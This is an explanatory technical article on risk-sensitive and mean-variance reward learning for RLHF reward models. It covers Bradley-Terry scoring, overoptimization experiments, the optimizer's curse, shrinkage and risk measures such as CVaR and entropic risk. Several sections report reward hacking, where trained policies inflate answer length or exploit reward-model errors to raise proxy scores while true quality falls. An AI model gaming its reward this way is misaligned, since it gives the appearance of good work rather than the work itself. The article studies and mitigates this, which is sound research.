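# Risk-sensitive and mean-variance reward learning for reinforcement learning agents and reward models

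## Reward models, reward hacking and the sources of variance

Risk-sensitive reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for agents whose reward is uncertain. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behavior with the highest expected reward. A risk-sensitive method also ranks a behavior lower when the spread around its expected reward is wide. The simplest version, the mean-variance objective, maximizes expected reward minus a coefficient λ times the variance. Some of the interest in these methods comes from settings where outcomes are random but everyone agrees what each outcome is worth. The rest comes from language models and other systems that learn their reward from human judgments. The learned reward is an estimate, and training tends to favor behaviors whose reward is overestimated. Researchers hope that a wide spread identifies those behaviors. How well this works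 depends on which variance is used, and papers use the word for at least four different quantities.

### Policies, returns and learned rewards

At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects over an episode (many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor). For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Much of the work on language models treats each prompt as a separate one-step episode, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The return is then the reward for one response.

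Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" That prompt comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses compared by human annotators, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked answers that the model had produced. The team used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that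 outputs a single number. Finally, the team trained the policy to produce answers that get high scores.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the left side is the probability that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters of r that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, that is, maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset.

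MultiPref contains two answers to the necklace prompt, a 356-word answer that goes through a numbered list of factors and a 53-word answer that calls the choice a matter of personal preference. Suppose that three people in four choose the long one. The score gap that fits is log 3, about 1.1, and the comparisons determine only this gap. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit as well as scores of 101.1 and 100, because a constant added to both cancels in the subtraction. The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward models that agree on every comparison can still output different numbers for the same response. Anyone who computes a variance across several reward models has to remove these offsets first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave their reward models a common zero point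 by shifting each one so that the starting policy's average reward was 0.

### What training does with a score

Once the reward model exists, the usual training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, taken over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π_ref, and the second term as a whole is called the *KL penalty*. Liu and colleagues say the penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting to responses where it can exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

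The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A constant added to every score cancels here too. The scores of the two necklace answers differ by log 3, so the odds of the long answer over the short one grow by a factor of 3^(1/β). The odds triple at β = 1 and grow 59,049-fold at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the short answer almost disappears unless the reference policy hardly ever gave the long one, even though one person in four preferred the short answer.

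Three procedures recur in the experiments. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the policy as it is, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *PPO* (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy in small, clipped steps toward responses that scored better than a second network, the value function, had predicted. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) does without that second network, which is typically as large as the policy itself according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024); it draws a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

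$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

so that responses above the group's average become more probable and those below it less so. All three take the score at face value. A score of 2 that rests on a thousand similar comparisons and a score of 2 that is a wild extrapolation have the same effect on the policy.

### Answers that grow without improving

The agent trains on a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the designers want but cannot compute. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward without the quality or outcome that the proxy stands for.

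Answer length is a well-documented case of reward hacking. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO against a publicly available reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares answers, the average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The win rate, corrected for the judge's bias toward length, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. When they repeated the training but scaled down the reward for long answers, the win rate reached 44.1 with an average of 859 tokens.

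In the same experiments, training against the reward model evidently taught the models something besides padding. The model with the bloated answers improved from 66.6 to 85.8 on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, though that score was not corrected for length. The larger Qwen3-8B more than doubled the length of its AlpacaEval answers, while its length-corrected win rate rose slightly, from 50.2 to 53.5.

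In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of the reward gained during PPO came from longer answers. They sorted answers from before and after PPO into bins of 20 tokens and measured how far the reward had risen within each bin. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from improvement at a given length. The share was 27% for a dataset of conversations and 53% for technical questions, where answers had started close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The team then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. In simulated comparisons against the starting model on WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model.

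*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that reward models score length so highly because annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with better or more complete ones. The imbalance in the data need not be large. Singhal and colleagues found that their preference datasets were only slightly imbalanced toward longer answers, yet their WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

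Li and colleagues' win rates cover only the start and end of training. Measuring the true reward throughout training with human labels would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, the *gold reward model*, in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy models on response pairs labeled by the gold model, then optimized the policy against a proxy. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward is still rising but the true reward is falling.

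### Four sources of variance

If the policy answers the necklace prompt with the long answer half the time and the short answer the other half, and their scores are fixed at 1.1 and 0, the reward has a mean of 0.55 and a variance of about 0.3. This variance comes from the randomness of the policy's own sampling. If the agent's task were to order the necklace, late parcels and sold-out shops would add randomness from the environment. Variance of this kind measures how much the outcome changes when the same policy runs again under the same reward function, which matters to a risk-averse agent. But it would be just as large if the reward function were perfectly correct, and further labeling would not reduce it.

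The standard deviation in the GRPO formula reflects this sort of variance. It measures how much scores differ across sampled responses, but not whether any one score is right. Dividing by it does not penalize risk. If all the responses in a group have nearly the same score, the division scales those tiny differences up to ordinary size, including any caused by errors in the reward model.

Annotators are another source of variance. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, and they disagreed about the necklace answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this disagreement to verbosity, since some people want the list of factors and others want two sentences. They find that annotators' preferences diverge in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. In the samples of diverging pairs they read, verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% respectively, and errors in the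 responses played a part in 14% and 24%. This variance measures how much people differ over a response. It is *aleatoric*, meaning that it lies in the preferences being measured. More annotators would make the estimate of disagreement more precise but would not reduce the disagreement.

A Bradley-Terry score cannot distinguish divided preferences from indifference. The fitted gap between a long and a short answer is zero if half the population firmly prefers each one, and also zero if everyone is indifferent. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't even narrow the gap when annotators diverge, and separate the two responses about as decisively as when annotators agree. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one large public reward model still gave the higher-scored response a 76% chance of winning, on average.

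Designers can also score one response in several ways at once. Ouyang and colleagues wanted answers that were helpful, honest and harmless, and a developer might add correctness or brevity. Say the long necklace answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for brevity, and the short one gets 0.5 for each, so both add up to 1. Here the spread between a response's scores shows whether it does well on every count or makes up for a low score with a high one. Each score may be exactly right, but adding them causes a practical problem. Li and colleagues show that when a developer adds a length term to the task reward with weight λ, GRPO passes the length term on to the policy at that fixed weight even where the task reward hardly distinguishes the responses in the group. The policy can then raise its reward just by writing less. In their runs it quickly shortened its answers and lost task reward at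 every λ they tried.

The last source of variance is the reward model's lack of data. If the contractors had compared other pairs, or if training had started from other random weights, the reward model would score the long necklace answer differently. The spread of these possible scores is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce. It indicates how far the learned score may be from the right one, and is the only one of the four quantities directly about errors in the learned reward.

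A simple case shows how it behaves. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, $r = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Liu and colleagues describe the standard large-sample result: after n comparisons, the estimated weights scatter around the true ones roughly as a normal distribution with covariance Σ/n. The variance of the estimated gap between two responses is then

$$\frac{d^\top \Sigma\, d}{n}, \qquad d = \phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)$$

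It shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and it is large when A and B differ in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered. A 2,000-token essay on necklaces is likely such a case if annotators seldom saw answers of that length. But the formula assumes that the model of the reward is correct, and Liu and colleagues regard valid inference with varied annotators and adaptively collected comparisons as largely an open problem.

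It is easy to mistake annotator disagreement for lack of data, because both can produce the same total. Code a person's vote as 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one, and let p be the probability of a 1, itself uncertain. The variance of the vote splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{vote}) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Suppose thousands of comparisons have established an even split, so that p is 0.5 for certain. The total variance is 0.25, all of it from the split in preferences. If instead everyone has the same preference but no data reveal which, p is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The total is again 0.25, but all of it comes from uncertainty about p. A method that penalizes the total treats the two cases alike, although more comparisons would reduce the variance only in the second.

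Gao and colleagues' experiment lacked two of the sources of variance. The gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no disagreement, and there was only one reward signal. Overoptimization still appeared, and a penalty on annotator disagreement could not have reduced it. With the proxy's size held at 12 million parameters, more comparisons brought higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But larger proxies generally did better as well, so some of the error probably came from what a small network could not represent, and a variance estimate that reflects only the shortage of data can miss that error.

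## Why maximizing an estimated reward favors its errors

Suppose a reward model scores some responses too high and others too low, but its errors average out to zero. The response with the highest score will still tend to have a positive error, because a positive error helps a response reach the top. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where an analyst ranks projects by estimated value and the top project tends to disappoint. Others call it the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.

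If three options are all worth 0 and each is estimated with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Someone who picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. Real differences between the options reduce this average disappointment, to 0.54 when the true values are spaced 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are spaced 3 apart. Both figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; their original paper greatly understated them as 0.22 and 0.00. The chance of picking the best option rises from one in three when all are equal to 73% at a spacing of 1 and 98% at a spacing of 3.

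*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes inflated estimates from bad choices in randomized experiments. Only a bad choice reduces the agent's reward. If the options look the same beforehand and every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice in expectation, so correcting its estimate doesn't change what the agent does. When some estimates are noisier than others, the noisy ones rank highest too often, which can lead to bad choices.

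### A fixed penalty against a growing search

Suppose an agent has 200 options, again all worth 0. Half of the scores have normal errors with standard deviation σ = 2, and the other half have normal errors with σ = 0.2. The highest of n scores with the same σ averages σκₙ, where κₙ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws, about 2.5 for n = 100. The highest score therefore averages about 5.0 in the noisier group and about 0.5 in the other, so an agent that picks the option with the highest score almost always picks one from the noisier group.

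A penalty of 1.5σ² takes 6 off every noisy score and only 0.06 off every quiet one, so the quiet group wins. With 10,000 options in each group, κₙ rises to about 3.85 and the noisy group wins again:

| Options per group | Error σ | Average best score | After subtracting 1.5σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

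If every option is truly worth 0, the agent's choice has no consequences. It matters if every quiet option is truly worth 0.5 and the noisy ones are still worth 0. With 10,000 options per group, the best quiet score after the penalty averages about 1.2, below the best noisy score of 1.7, so the agent usually picks a noisy option and loses 0.5.

The overstatement grows in proportion to σ and with the amount of search, while the penalty grows with σ² and doesn't depend on the search. In the original version of the example, keeping the quiet group ahead requires λ to exceed about 1.75 with 10,000 options per group and about 2.2 with a million. The required λ grows slowly, though it grows faster if the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A developer who runs best-of-n sampling knows n, but reinforcement learning has no equivalent count because the policy that generates the options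 keeps changing.

### Shrinkage and risk aversion

A Bayesian agent deals with noisy scores without any penalty. It combines each score with a prior belief about how much true rewards vary. If that prior is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and a score s has error variance σ², the true reward r has

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,s, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r \mid s) = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

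With τ² = 1, a noisy score of 5 shrinks to 1.0, while a quiet score of 2 shrinks only to about 1.92. The agent picks the quiet option because its expected reward is higher, not because it is averse to risk. It would pick the noisy option if the two expected rewards were reversed.

Shrinkage also removes the optimizer's curse, provided the prior and the error variances are right. The posterior mean is the average true reward given the scores, and the agent chooses using only those scores, so its choice adds no bias, however many options it compares. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment for this reason and describe it as "disciplined skepticism".

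A risk-averse agent lowers its estimates further than a Bayesian agent does, by subtracting a penalty for variance. If the noisy score rises to 10, it shrinks to 2.0, and the Bayesian agent now prefers the noisy option to the quiet one, which it values at 1.92. The posterior variances are 0.8 for the noisy option and about 0.04 for the quiet one. An agent that also subtracts 1.5 times the variance values the options at 0.8 and 1.87, so it chooses the quiet one, giving up 0.08 of expected reward for a much smaller variance.

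Risk aversion is easy to confuse with correcting for estimation error, because a variance penalty on raw scores partly corrects overestimates, though more crudely than shrinkage does. The penalty subtracts 6 from noisy scores of 5 and −5 alike, whereas shrinkage moves them to 1 and −1. If an agent does better with a variance penalty than without one, the improvement may come entirely from correcting overestimates, so it doesn't show that the agent should be averse to risk.

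Subtracting more than shrinkage requires makes sense if losses matter more than equal gains. A medical assistant that is sometimes far better than expected and sometimes equally far worse may be unacceptable even if its average is good. But if the rewards for harmful answers already fully reflect how much the designers care about the harm, a further penalty for spread counts the same concern twice.

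The extra subtraction can also make sense when the posterior is miscalibrated. When all the options are worth 0, the prior with variance 1 shrinks the best of 10,000 noisy scores from 7.7 to 1.5 and the best quiet score from 0.8 to 0.7, so the Bayesian picks a noisy option. The correct prior variance was 0, which an analyst could have inferred from the quiet scores because their spread is no larger than their errors would produce.

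Checking a model against past data doesn't always help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, past treatments were random, and the analyst splits the sample, yet none of the predicted benefit of the recommended treatment is real. The model is accurate on average over the treatments in the data, but the optimizer selects a treatment for which the model is inaccurate. A variance penalty helps here only if the estimated variance is large for that treatment.

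Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how well shrinkage works in experiments where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Each generation produces four rewrites, which the loop scores on a small set of questions. The simplest rule keeps the best rewrite if it beats the current instructions. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, it did so by 1 to 5 points.

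Shrinkage corrected the winners' measured advantages over their own generation well. In one check with 16 questions, these advantages differed from the held-out value by 5.0 points on average. After shrinkage by a factor estimated from the loop's own records, the difference was within 0.6 points. Yet an acceptance rule based on the posterior mean did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. This may be partly because rewrites of the same instructions have similar error variances, so shrinkage hardly changes their ranking. Hu and Tang also point out that the loop reuses its questions. The current instructions' scores on those questions have usually benefited from luck, which may already make it harder for a new rewrite to win, though the experiments don't isolate this mechanism.

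### The gold-model experiments

The optimizer's curse explains why the proxy overestimates the true reward. Overoptimization is worse because the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues measured both with the gold-model design, which later researchers reused, for example to test ensembles of reward models. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 comparisons. In the main runs, a policy of 1.2 billion parameters optimized against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by PPO.

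One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Single prompts are erratic like this, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues fitted

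$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where R is the gold reward and π_init is the policy before optimization. (The β here is a fitted constant, not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The α term describes how fast the gold reward rises at first and the β term how strongly it bends down. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, and the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are only illustrative values, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25, or n of about 1,400. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

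Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Independent normal noise with a fixed variance doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus such noise, the expected gold reward is the proxy reward multiplied by the shrinkage factor, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

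True reward can also fall as the number of options grows if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and one option in a hundred has a noisy score (σ = 2) while the rest have quiet ones (σ = 0.2). Picking the highest of 100 scores yields a true reward of about 2.2, because the single noisy option seldom wins. Among 10,000 options, 100 are noisy, one of them nearly always wins, and the true reward drops to about 1.2. An agent that first shrank each score toward the mean according to its noise variance would get about 3.8. Knowing the variance helps a great deal here, but it may not help with a proxy that has learned to reward length, because several reward models trained on the same data could all extrapolate in the same way and show little variance.

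In the best-of-n curves, both α and β varied roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning curves, the team could keep α the same for all proxy sizes and let only β fall as the proxy grew, so larger proxies mainly delayed and softened the decline.

The coefficients followed no such clean pattern as the number of comparisons grew. Using four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

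The 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized about as much as the 1.2-billion-parameter one. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early and did not improve it at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

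### Measurements since 2022

The downturn also appears in *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward and finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the particular formula.

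The true reward doesn't have to fall as selection gets stronger. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible courses for it: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant. *APLOT* (2025) reports a best-of-n test with a 27-billion-parameter gold model, in which the gold score of responses picked by APLOT's own reward model kept rising over the whole range tested, though this can't show what would happen with a larger n.

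Retraining the reward model on new comparisons reduces overoptimization. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and retrained the reward model. In the first round, the average gold score dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every method they tested.

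Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original policy. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, even with a newer reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures the effect of data in the most detail. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, the team found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold reward. This maximum grew roughly with √(log M), a formula that explained 97 to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. A plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the experiment is much stronger evidence against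 growth in proportion to M or √M than it is for √(log M) in particular.

Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. No policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the starting policy, where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data say nothing about the others, so the best an agent can do is find the highest of about 2pM draws, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 40% if p is close to 1.

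In this model, the divergence budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one allows overoptimization. But the budget is an average over prompts, and the model treats all prompts as equally well covered. A real dataset may contain thousands of comparisons about programming and hardly any about necklaces, and a single overall budget doesn't keep the policy closer to its starting point on prompts about necklaces.

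## Objectives that trade expected reward against spread

Suppose ten reward models score two answers to the necklace prompt. Eight of them give answer A a 3 and the other two give it −1. Five give answer B a 1.3 and the other five give it 1.7. A has the higher mean, 2.2 against 1.5, but its variance is 2.56 and B's is 0.04. Training requires a single number for each answer, so the developer has to choose a *risk measure*, a rule that turns a distribution of rewards into one number. The mean is the simplest risk measure, and it ranks A higher. Most alternatives rank B higher, though for different reasons and with coefficients that mean different things.

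### Subtracting the variance or the standard deviation

The mean-variance objective, μ − λσ², comes from finance. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) rejected the rule that investors should maximize expected return alone, because under that rule no diversified portfolio is better than putting everything into the security with the highest expected return. He proposed treating expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable, but did not specify how to weigh one against the other. He described the *efficient* portfolios, which have the least variance for their expected return and the highest expected return for their variance, and left the choice among them to the investor, whereas fixing λ makes that choice in advance.

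*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) applies the mean-variance objective to language models. Several reward models score each answer, and the objective is the mean of their scores minus λ times the variance. For example, answer A might have a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 2.56, and answer B a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.04. With λ = 0.5, A gets 2.2 − 1.28 = 0.92 and B gets 1.5 − 0.02 = 1.48, so B scores higher. The two answers tie when λ is about 0.28.

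Variance is in squared units of reward, so λ is in units of one over reward. If the developer divides every score by 10 and leaves λ at 0.5, A ranks first again, by 0.21 to 0.15. Bradley-Terry scores have a natural unit, since a gap of 1 always means the same odds, but any later rescaling, for example to a standard deviation of 1, changes the λ that produces a given ranking.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, μ − kσ, avoids this problem because k is a pure number. Whatever the units, the answers tie at k = 0.5 and B scores higher than A at k = 1 (1.3 against 0.6 in this example). Markowitz remarked that an investor who cares about the standard deviation instead of the variance still chooses an efficient portfolio, though a given k and a given λ can lead to different ones.

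Penalizing the standard deviation also corrects the optimizer's curse better than penalizing the variance. When n options are equally good and their scores are equally noisy, the highest score overstates the true value by κₙσ on average. Subtracting κₙ standard deviations removes this bias at any noise level, whereas a variance penalty would need a different λ for each level.

Markowitz's investor can lower the variance by holding securities whose returns don't move together, and a policy can do something similar. If two responses have independent reward errors of variance 1, a policy that gives each of them half the time has an average reward with a variance of 0.5. Coste and colleagues subtract the penalty from each response's score separately, so the policy would still be penalized for a variance of 1.

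Both penalties treat deviations above the mean the same as deviations below it. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, show how this can make a robot choose the worse controller. One controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs. Another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances, so its cost is never lower and sometimes higher. But the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first controller and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimizes this sum picks the second, because the variance penalty counts the first controller's occasional cost of 1 against it. Minimizing the mean plus one standard deviation leads to the same mistake, since that sum is 3.62 for the first controller and 3.58 for the second.

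Majumdar and Pavone call the property that fails here *monotonicity*. It is one of six properties they propose for any sensible risk measure. Their table lists mean-variance as having only one of them, which is that outcomes with the same distribution get the same score. The table seems too strict on one point, because mean-variance also has the property they call translation invariance. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. Reward models need this property because a Bradley-Terry score has an arbitrary offset for each prompt. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) faults mean-variance on monotonicity and on positive homogeneity, which requires the measured risk to scale in proportion when the units change.

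### Minima, quantiles and CVaR

Taking the lowest score, which Coste and colleagues call worst-case optimization, avoids the monotonicity problem. It scores A at −1 and B at 1.3, requires no coefficient and isn't affected by unusually high scores. But the result depends on how many models the developer trains. If a response's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of five averages 1.16σ below the mean and the lowest of ten averages 1.54σ below it, so adding models lowers the result even when the spread stays the same. Worst-case optimization can also be too strict to be useful, as in Majumdar and Pavone's example of an autonomous car that would never leave the garage because its goal is never to crash.

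A low quantile, known in finance as *value at risk*, is less strict, but it does not reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. Only 20% of A's scores are low, so their 25% quantile is 3, and it would still be 3 if the two models that gave the low scores had given −1,000. Majumdar and Pavone construct a case where value at risk favors an option with a 20% chance of losing 10 billion over one that never loses more than 3, because a less important loss falls from 2 to 1.99.

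CVaR (conditional value at risk) fixes this by averaging over all of the worst fraction α. For A, the worst 20% averages −1. The worst half, two scores of −1 and three of 3, averages 1.4, slightly above B's 1.3. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α goes to 0. Since α is a proportion, it has no units. Unexpectedly high scores outside the worst α fraction have no effect, and raising any score can never lower the CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines for banks from value at risk to CVaR. A small α makes little sense with only a handful of reward models, though, because with five models, CVaR at any α up to 0.2 is just the lowest score.

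### Entropic risk

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper without training experiments, propose one formula that covers the mean, the variance penalty and the minimum. The formula is the *entropic risk* of the reward:

$$\tilde r \;=\; -\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential gives low rewards more influence than high ones, and the logarithm converts the result back to units of reward. The coefficient β is also in units of reward, and a smaller β means more caution. At β = 1, the expectation for A is 0.8e⁻³ + 0.2e ≈ 0.583, and its negative logarithm is 0.54. The same calculation gives 1.48 for B.

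To see where the variance comes in, write r = μ + d, where d has mean zero. The μ comes out of the logarithm, leaving

$$\tilde r = \mu - \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-d/\beta}\big] \approx \mu - \beta \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\Big) \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The first approximation expands the exponential to second order, where the linear term vanishes because d averages zero. The second uses log(1 + x) ≈ x. Both require the spread to be small relative to β. Expanding the logarithm in full, which statisticians call the cumulant expansion, gives

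$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\beta^2}\cdot\frac{\kappa_3}{6} - \frac{1}{\beta^3}\cdot\frac{\kappa_4}{24} + \cdots$$

Here κ₃ is the average of d³, which is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low rewards, and κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are. For a normal distribution, κ₃, κ₄ and all later terms are zero, so μ − σ²/(2β) is exact however small β is. This expression is the mean-variance objective with λ = 1/(2β).

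The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks to zero. When β is small, the lowest scores dominate the expectation, so if m of K models give the lowest score, the result is approximately that score plus β log(K/m). For A, this approximation is −1 + β log 5, or −0.60 at β = 0.25.

The Gaussian approximation works well for B, where it stays within 0.01 of the exact value for every β below. It works badly for A, whose scores are lopsided:

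| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, Gaussian approximation | A, exact | B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.88 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −2.92 | −0.60 | 1.43 |

At β = 2 the approximation still favors A, while the exact formula favors B because it accounts for A's spread being mostly below the mean. At β = 0.25 the approximation instead undervalues A, giving it −2.92 although no model scored it below −1. The approximation for A falls below −1 whenever β is less than 0.4. Hahami and colleagues point out the same failure in an ensemble of ten with eight high scores and two low ones. Adding the κ₃ term doesn't reliably help. With it, the approximation gives the correct value of 1.82 at β = 4, but at β = 1 it gives −0.10, which is further from the exact value than the result without the term.

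The risk measures compare as follows, with λ = 0.5, k = 1, β = 1 and α = 0.2:

| Objective | Unit of the coefficient | Effect of raising an already high score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | no coefficient | raises the result | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| μ − λσ² | 1/reward | can lower it | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| μ − kσ | none | can lower it | 0.60 | 1.30 |
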